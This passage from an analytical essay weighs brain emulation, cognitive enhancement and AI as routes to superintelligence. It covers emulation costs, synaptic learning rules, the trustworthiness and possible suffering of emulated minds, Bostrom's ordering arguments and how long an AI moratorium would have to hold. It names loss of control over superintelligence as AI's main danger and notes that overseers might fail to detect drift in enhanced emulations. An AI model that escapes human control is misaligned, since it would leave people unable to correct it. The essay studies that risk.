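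In September 2026, Google and the Janelia research campus published a connectome of the male fruit fly that includes the nerve cord. Januszewski and Jain (2026) present it as an advance for neuroscience in *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map*. It has more than 166,000 neurons, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*. Within days, hobbyists had used it to play video games. Mineault looked at the code for several of these demonstrations and found that most did not carry signals all the way from the senses to the muscles. One could play only the track it had trained on. But the new map does give researchers the nerve cord, which Eon lacked.

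Eon says it wants to emulate a mouse brain within two years. *No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer* calls that timeline ambitious, "to put it generously". Schons expects an accurate emulation of a fly or a young zebrafish in three to eight years, given about $100 million. If that succeeds, a mouse might follow in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human in the late 2040s for tens of billions. Schons adds that the human date could easily slip by 20 to 50 years. The Allen Institute gives the same range for small animals and says a human emulation is a few decades away, but one of its scientists helped to write the 2025 report, so its forecast is not independent.

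Cost alone need not rule this out, since AI companies already seek sums of that size from investors. Fewer than 500 people work directly on brain emulation, so a large new programme could make a significant difference. Some of its discoveries might also help AI developers, however. Schons doubts that AI will shorten the schedule dramatically, because much of the work is handling tissue and waiting for chemical reactions.

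### How synapses change

The fly model keeps the strength of each connection fixed, but in a living brain these strengths change constantly, which is thought to be how animals learn. Mineault notes that wiring drives most of a fly's behaviour and differs little from one fly to another, whereas learning does much more to shape the mammalian cortex. An approach that works for flies could therefore fail for people.

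Synapses change at several speeds. They weaken or strengthen temporarily with use over seconds, and can change more permanently over minutes to days. Over days to weeks, neurons grow new synapses and lose old ones. Current large-scale models include at most the temporary changes. A human emulation built this way might react sensibly for a short while, but it could not form lasting memories.

Neuroscientists do have simple rules for lasting changes. In spike-timing-dependent plasticity, a synapse grows stronger if the sending neuron fires just before the receiving one, and weaker if it fires just after. A common formula for the strengthening is

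Δw = A × e^(−t/τ)

where t is the time between the two firings, A is the largest possible change and τ sets how quickly the effect fades. If A is 1% and τ is 20 milliseconds, a gap of 10 milliseconds strengthens the synapse by 0.61%, and a gap of 40 milliseconds by only 0.14%.

Such rules match some laboratory experiments, but the basic versions give wrong results when neurons fire in bursts or at different rates. They also omit sleep, stress and hormones, all of which affect what people remember. Small errors could compound. If a faulty rule made a synapse 1% too strong every day, the synapse would be about 38 times too strong after a year. Real brains have mechanisms that keep their synapses in balance, and an emulation would have to reproduce those mechanisms too.

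Better rules are hard to find because researchers must kill an animal to see its synapses in full detail. Each brain therefore provides only one snapshot, so the task is like working out the rules of chess from single photographs of many different games. Scientists could grow neurons in dishes, stimulate them and preserve them at different times, but those neurons may not learn as they would in a brain. Simulating a synapse atom by atom can't yet replace these experiments, because even powerful computers can cover only a few microseconds, while some of the relevant processes take seconds.

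### The cost of running one person

Suppose scientists solved all of this. A memo posted on an online forum in 2026 estimates what one human emulation would cost to run. The estimate is rough, and an AI model wrote most of the appendices with the detailed calculations, but readers can check the main steps against the 2025 report.

The memo uses the more detailed of the report's two scenarios, which divides each neuron into five sections. It gives 3.45 million operations a second for each neuron and 80,000 for each of the brain's 170 trillion synapses:

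neurons: 8.6 × 10^10 × 3.45 × 10^6 ≈ 3 × 10^17

synapses: 1.7 × 10^14 × 8 × 10^4 ≈ 1.4 × 10^19

The total is about 1.4 × 10^19 operations a second, close to Schons's figure of 10^19. An Nvidia H100 chip can do only about 6.7 × 10^13 operations a second on this kind of calculation, a small fraction of its top speed. The emulation would therefore need around 200,000 chips.

Most of that work is unnecessary. The program updates every synapse 10,000 times a second, although a typical neuron may fire only about once a second. If it updated a synapse only when a signal arrived, each synapse would need about 100 operations a second instead of 80,000. The total would drop to about 3 × 10^17 operations a second, which 5,000 chips could handle. Zanichelli and colleagues also expect this method to save a couple of orders of magnitude.

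The limit is then memory, because the chips must store the current state of every synapse. The memo estimates that this takes 1 to 3.5 petabytes (a petabyte is a million gigabytes). An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so one emulation would need roughly 10,000 to 40,000 chips. With 20,000 chips at $2 an hour each, it would cost

20,000 × $2 = $40,000 an hour

Schons also arrives at 20,000 chips, but this is weaker support than it seems, because Schons assumes much simpler neurons and both estimates draw on the same report. Newer chips with 288 gigabytes of memory would reduce the number to about 5,600, though each costs more. The number could also be higher, because neither scenario includes hormones or the brain's many non-neuronal cells, and a faithful model might need hundreds of sections per neuron instead of five.

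At $40,000 an hour, an emulation would cost 200 times as much as an expert who charges $200. According to the memo, current hardware might run it at five times normal speed, which would reduce the cost to $8,000 per hour of work. Going much faster is difficult because thousands of chips have to exchange signals after every 0.1 milliseconds of brain time.

The comparison with AI is much worse for emulation. At $30 per million tokens, a language model can write a 2,000-word document for about nine cents. If an emulated person took two hours to write the same document, it would cost $80,000, almost 900,000 times as much.

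These are today's prices, however, and nobody expects a human emulation for decades. If the cost of computing halved every two years, $40,000 would shrink to about $39 after twenty years, which is less than many people earn. Cost may therefore not prevent emulations from competing with human workers, but it is more likely to prevent them from competing with AI, which would run on the same cheaper chips.

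### Would it be the same person?

An emulation might still be worth the extra cost if people could trust it more than an AI system. Developers have to train an AI system to act on human values, whereas an emulation of a kind and careful person would, in principle, already have them. A laboratory could make a hundred copies of a trusted scientist and have them work on making AI safe. Some people hope to gradually enhance an emulation until it becomes a superintelligence that still cares about people. Schons first studied emulation partly because it might make AI safer, but has become less certain as AI has advanced.

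This hope depends on copying a particular person, but the first emulations would probably not be copies of any one person. Schons expects researchers to combine data from many brains, because no single brain will provide enough. The resulting mind might have ordinary human feelings, but it would have no past conduct that people could use to judge its character.

A copy of a specific person could also be distorted. People can lose a lot of brain tissue and still think and talk, yet a small dose of a drug can alter their mood, memory or judgement. An emulation with slightly wrong rules for its synapses might therefore sound normal but behave like someone who is permanently drunk. Friends could miss the problem in an afternoon of questions, because some errors would appear only after months of learning.

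An emulation's lack of a body might also matter. Hormones influence mood and motivation, and people learn to move with limbs of a particular length and weight. But people who lose limbs, sight or hearing remain themselves, which suggests that a fairly simple virtual body might be enough.

Scanning would also destroy the original brain. Volunteers would have to be dying already or willing to die, so few healthy scientists would volunteer. If researchers later found that they had failed to record some essential molecule, they could not scan the brain again.

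Even a perfect copy of a trustworthy person might not stay trustworthy. It would wake up without a body, perhaps among hundreds of duplicates, and with far more influence than the original ever had. The person's decent behaviour in ordinary life is limited evidence of how the copy would act under these conditions. Enhancing the copy would change it further, and its overseers might find those changes harder to identify than changes in a system they had designed.

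### Suffering and the misuse of copies

An emulation might be able to suffer. If conscious experience depends on what neurons do rather than what they are made of, a faithful copy of a human brain would have experiences like ours. Philosophers disagree about this, and there is no accepted test for consciousness. Mineault says today's virtual flies are not conscious, which is plausible because the models leave out so much. It would be harder to deny that an emulated person was conscious if they begged not to be switched off. Developers would also have to run many faulty versions before they had a good one, and some of these might be in distress without being able to express it.

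Copying emulated people makes abuse easier to repeat. Someone who stole a person's file could interrogate them, restore the saved copy and try again until something worked. An employer could test thousands of slightly altered versions and keep the most obedient one. In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson predicted that competition between copies would push their wages down to about the cost of running them. A dictator with loyal copies could staff a government without anyone else's cooperation.

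The need for so much hardware would offer some protection at first. As long as an emulation needs thousands of advanced chips, only governments and large companies could run one, and a stolen file would be useless to most thieves. Inspectors under the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues would already be monitoring computers of that size, so they could also watch for emulations. They would need rules on whether to allow emulations and on what an emulated person could demand from the owner of the chips.

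## Does it matter which route comes first, and can the order be chosen?

Enhanced or emulated people could help make superintelligence safe only if they arrived before it. In chapter 14 of *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom favors improving human cognition before anyone builds a superintelligent machine, but he is much less sure that brain emulation should come first.

### Bostrom's preferred order

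Bostrom distinguishes state risks from step risks. A state risk, such as an asteroid strike or a nuclear war, builds up for as long as humanity remains vulnerable to it. A step risk comes with a single event, such as the creation of the first superintelligence.

*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) roughly estimates both, drawing partly on figures from the philosopher Toby Ord. State risks have about a 0.003% chance per year of causing an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction. Superintelligence built in 2022 would have had perhaps a 50% chance of causing one, and each further year of alignment research might lower that by one percentage point. On these figures, a year's delay removes about 300 times as much risk as it adds. The one-point figure is little more than a guess, but delay would still reduce overall risk if that figure were a hundred times too high.

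Other new technologies make delay less attractive. Ord's estimates for engineered pandemics and similar dangers add up to about 8% this century, against 10% for AI. If humanity had to survive those technologies and then AI, the total risk would be

1 − 0.92 × 0.90 ≈ 17%

If a safe superintelligence came first and prevented the other disasters, the total risk would be 10%. This is why Bostrom would rather superintelligence arrive before, for example, advanced nanotechnology. But hurrying leaves less time for alignment research. If each lost year added one percentage point of risk, building superintelligence about seven years earlier would cancel the advantage.

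Cognitive enhancement would probably bring AI sooner too. Bostrom (2014), in *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, accepts that smarter people would make faster progress in computer science. He still favours enhancing people first, because more competent people would then build and oversee the machines. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* adds that developers can improve AI by trial and error, while alignment may demand more foresight and mathematical ability. Enhancement might therefore help alignment more than it helps AI development.

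Suppose that, at today's pace, superintelligence needs 30 more years of research and alignment needs 50. Researchers would have finished 60% of the alignment work when superintelligence arrived. If enhanced people doubled the speed of both, superintelligence would arrive in 15 years, with alignment still 60% finished. If they doubled the speed of AI research but tripled that of alignment research, alignment would be 90% finished. The benefit depends on how much more they would speed up alignment research than AI research, which nobody can measure yet.

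### A second transition

An emulated population would probably go on to build AI, so emulation could add a dangerous transition instead of replacing one. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with Carl Shulman, Salamon describes emulation as an unstable resting point that may still help people build safe AI.

*Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's summary of part of the chapter, gives reasons why the second transition might be gentler. Emulations would already be numerous and fast, so new AI would not be as far ahead of the minds trying to control it. The group that led in emulation might also be far enough ahead to develop AI without rivals close behind. *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence* (Eth, 2017) concludes that it would be better to develop emulation before AI, partly because emulations could be smarter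 and think faster than biological researchers.

Bostrom's own verdict is less favourable. He thinks emulation would probably make the first transition safer, but that the combined effect of two transitions is unclear. Some invented numbers show why. Suppose AI built directly by humans has a 30% chance of ending in disaster. Emulation has a 10% chance, and AI later built by emulations has a chance x. The total risk of the emulation route is

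1 − 0.9 × (1 − x)

If x is 25%, the total is 32.5%, which is worse than building AI directly. If x is 15%, the total is 23.5%. Emulations would have to reduce the danger of AI from 30% to below about 22% to outweigh the danger they add.

### How one technology brings another

This calculation assumes that people who try to build an emulation get one. Bostrom warns that some technologies are coupled, meaning that progress towards one makes another more likely. Brain research could lead to neuromorphic AI, which borrows some of the brain's working principles without copying any particular brain.

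An emulation must reproduce almost all of the brain's machinery correctly, while a programmer might need only a few of the brain's principles to build a powerful neuromorphic AI. Bostrom therefore expects emulation research to lead to neuromorphic AI before it produces even a crude, distorted copy of a human mind. He considers this a bad way to reach superintelligence, because developers could succeed without fully understanding what they had built. Eth agrees that neuromorphic AI would be messy and hard to align, and adds that it would lack human safeguards such as compassion.

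Suppose a push for emulation has a chance c of producing neuromorphic AI first, and that this carries a 50% risk of disaster. With x at 15%, the push is safer than building AI directly only if

0.5c + 0.235(1 − c) < 0.3

which requires c to be below about 25%.

Some opponents of emulation research think c is far higher than that. They argue that the research does harm until it is nearly complete, because solving even a small share of the problems could give AI companies something useful, such as an accurate model of how neurons learn. Those companies are better placed to exploit it than anyone trying to copy a whole person. Flourish, a company with about $500 million in funding, plans to collect data to look for the brain's core algorithm. Emulation researchers may also use machine learning to fill gaps in their knowledge. It is easier to train a program to be useful than to be human, so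 the resulting program could become more capable without becoming more like a person.

The 2026 memo on the cost of emulation gives a reason to doubt that the effect is large. It lists twenty major advances in deep learning, of which only two drew heavily on neuroscience: the idea of a neural network in 1958, and a design for recognising images in 1989. By the memo's guess, neuroscience accounts for about 3% of progress in AI, and $100 million would be about 7% of a year's spending on the relevant research. Multiplying the two gives 0.2% of a year, so the money would bring advanced AI forward by less than a day. More generous assumptions raise this to four days.

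But that estimate is an average based on a period when neuroscientists understood little about how the brain learns. The opponents' argument concerns a project that gets close to success, whose researchers would know far more. Both could be right, in which case a small programme does little harm and a very successful one could do a lot.

Researchers could try to avoid the dangerous parts by mapping the brain's wiring without studying its learning rules, an approach that even the opponents find less worrying. But an emulation without those rules could not form lasting memories, so it would be of little use for alignment research. Researchers could also work in secret, but few large projects stay secret for decades. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) also tentatively conclude that open research would make emulation safer, provided people can secure the computers that run it.

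Eth would instead speed up the tools that emulation needs most. Much of the brain's processing takes place inside cells, so Eth thinks emulation is unlikely without nanoscale probes that can record it. Developing these probes would favour emulation over neuromorphic AI if neuromorphic AI can be built with less detail. But the recordings might also reveal the principles that builders of neuromorphic AI lack, so the advantage is uncertain.

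### The three routes compared

| | AI | Cognitive enhancement | Whole brain emulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Time to a large effect** | Already under way | Late 2060s for repeated embryo selection, if the science succeeds | Late 2040s at best, and possibly 20 to 50 years later |
| **Cost** | Tens of billions of dollars for a leading company | Up to $50,000 per couple, plus IVF, for today's weak methods; unknown for stronger ones | Tens of billions of dollars for the first human |
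| **Who could pursue it** | A handful of leading companies | Many clinics for embryo selection; specialist laboratories for stronger methods | Governments and large companies; fewer than 500 people work on it now |
| **Ease of stopping midway** | Hard, because chips and models remain and algorithms keep improving | Fairly easy, because results take decades | Easy before the first human emulation, but partial results remain useful for AI |
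| **Main danger** | Loss of control over superintelligence | Harm to children, and faster work on dangerous technologies | Neuromorphic AI, and the abuse of emulated people |
| **Present restraints** | Mostly voluntary promises | Bans on heritable editing in much of the world | Lack of money and knowledge |

The routes that are easiest to stop are also the slowest. Anyone who wants enhancement or emulation to come first must therefore hold back AI, the technology with the most funding, for as long as the slower route takes.

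### How long a moratorium would have to last

If a moratorium on AI has a 5% chance of collapsing each year, the chance that it lasts n years is 0.95^n:

| Project | Years needed | Chance that the moratorium outlasts it |
|---|---|---|
| Emulation, with advanced AI doing most of the research | 2 | 0.90 |
| Emulation on Schons's fastest schedule | About 20 | 0.36 |
| Repeated embryo selection, until the children are 25 | About 40 | 0.13 |

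A 40-year project would have an even chance of lasting to the end only if the yearly risk of collapse were about 1.7%. A risk that low is conceivable, since AI Impacts found that most historical pauses in technology lasted about fifty years. A constant yearly risk of 2% gives an average of fifty years and a 45% chance of lasting forty. But the companies that gave up American reactors or geoengineering had little to gain from continuing, whereas AI companies have a great deal to gain.

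The risk of the moratorium collapsing might also grow over time, because better algorithms would let smaller groups train dangerous systems. If the risk were 2% a year for the first twenty years and 8% a year for the next twenty, a 20-year project would have a 67% chance of finishing before a collapse, and a 40-year project would have a 13% chance. The real odds are a little better, because superintelligence would not arrive immediately after a collapse.

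Benson-Tilsen uses similar reasoning to argue for starting work on enhancement now. Finishing a year sooner helps as much as guaranteeing the moratorium for an extra year, because either way the project spends one less year at risk. If the moratorium has a 5% chance of failing each year, shortening a project from 40 years to 30 raises its chance of finishing in time from 13% to 21%.

However, research cannot shorten the 25 years the children would need to grow up, and the moratorium would have only a 28% chance of lasting even that long. Enhancement before birth therefore depends on an unusually long moratorium, even if the research is well funded.

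Emulation does not require waiting for children to grow up, but the 2026 memo finds that early spending would save very little time there too. It assumes that advanced AI arrives first, governments then halt further AI development, and researchers use the AI they already have to build an emulation. This would still take at least about a year, because people must grow neurons, test the method on mice and scan a brain. Spending $100 million beforehand would save three to nine days, since the AI would quickly redo most of the earlier work.

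Finishing sooner matters only if the moratorium would have collapsed during the time saved. If h is the chance of collapse per month, T the months needed and Δ the months saved, the probability of this is roughly

hΔ × e^(−hT)

The early spending is unlikely to make the difference if the moratorium is very stable, because the project would have finished anyway, or if it is very unstable, because it would collapse long before the project was ready. The probability is highest when h = 1/T, where it equals Δ/(eT). With T = 12 and Δ = 0.3, that is 0.9%. The memo also gives only about a 1% chance that the world will agree on a moratorium and that emulations will prove useful during it. Multiplying the two gives about a one in ten thousand chance that the early spending makes the difference.

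That estimate depends heavily on when the moratorium begins. If governments halted AI before it could do most of the neuroscience, people would have to do that work themselves over decades. Early spending could then save far more than nine days, but the moratorium would have to last those decades.

### Has AI progress already settled the order?

It may be too late to choose the order, because AI is already far ahead of emulation. Developers use AI to build better AI, while nobody has emulated even a worm. The memo's forecast is that AGI will arrive within twenty years, probably within ten, and emulation only afterwards. According to *Superintelligence 27*, one condition that favours promoting emulation is that it and AI would otherwise arrive at about the same time. That condition no longer seems to hold, because a small effort to speed up emulation cannot overcome a gap of decades.

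Benson-Tilsen objects that nobody has good grounds for being more than 80% sure that AGI will arrive within 15 years. That objection has become harder to defend as AI takes over more of the research. Even if there is a 20% chance that AGI will take longer than 15 years, it would probably still arrive before the slower routes unless there were a moratorium.

Progress has also weakened one argument against slowing AI. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a university seminar's reconstruction of the book, includes the claim that society will prepare for superintelligence only once a large effort to build it is under way, so starting early gives people longer to prepare. That effort is now well under way, so this is no longer a reason to hurry.

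Bostrom has become more favourable to faster AI development. Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development* (2026) describes a working paper in which he argues for cautious acceleration, based on the interests of people alive today. Those interests count strongly against waiting for enhancement. A person who is 50 now would be over 90 when the first children of repeated embryo selection turned 25, and might not live to benefit. People who give more weight to future generations have more reason to accept the delay.

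Even if AI comes first, people can still influence the order in which its abilities arrive. IFP's *Preparing for Launch* argues that this order may matter as much as which abilities developers create, and recommends that the United States speed up beneficial and defensive uses. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* suggests ways to get some of the benefits of enhancement without waiting for enhanced people. Funders could train more alignment researchers and divide hard problems among them. Researchers could also turn vague safety problems into concrete tests, and then make progress by trial and error as AI developers do. None of these measures requires a moratorium, but they will help less if alignment includes a problem that people must solve correctly the first time.
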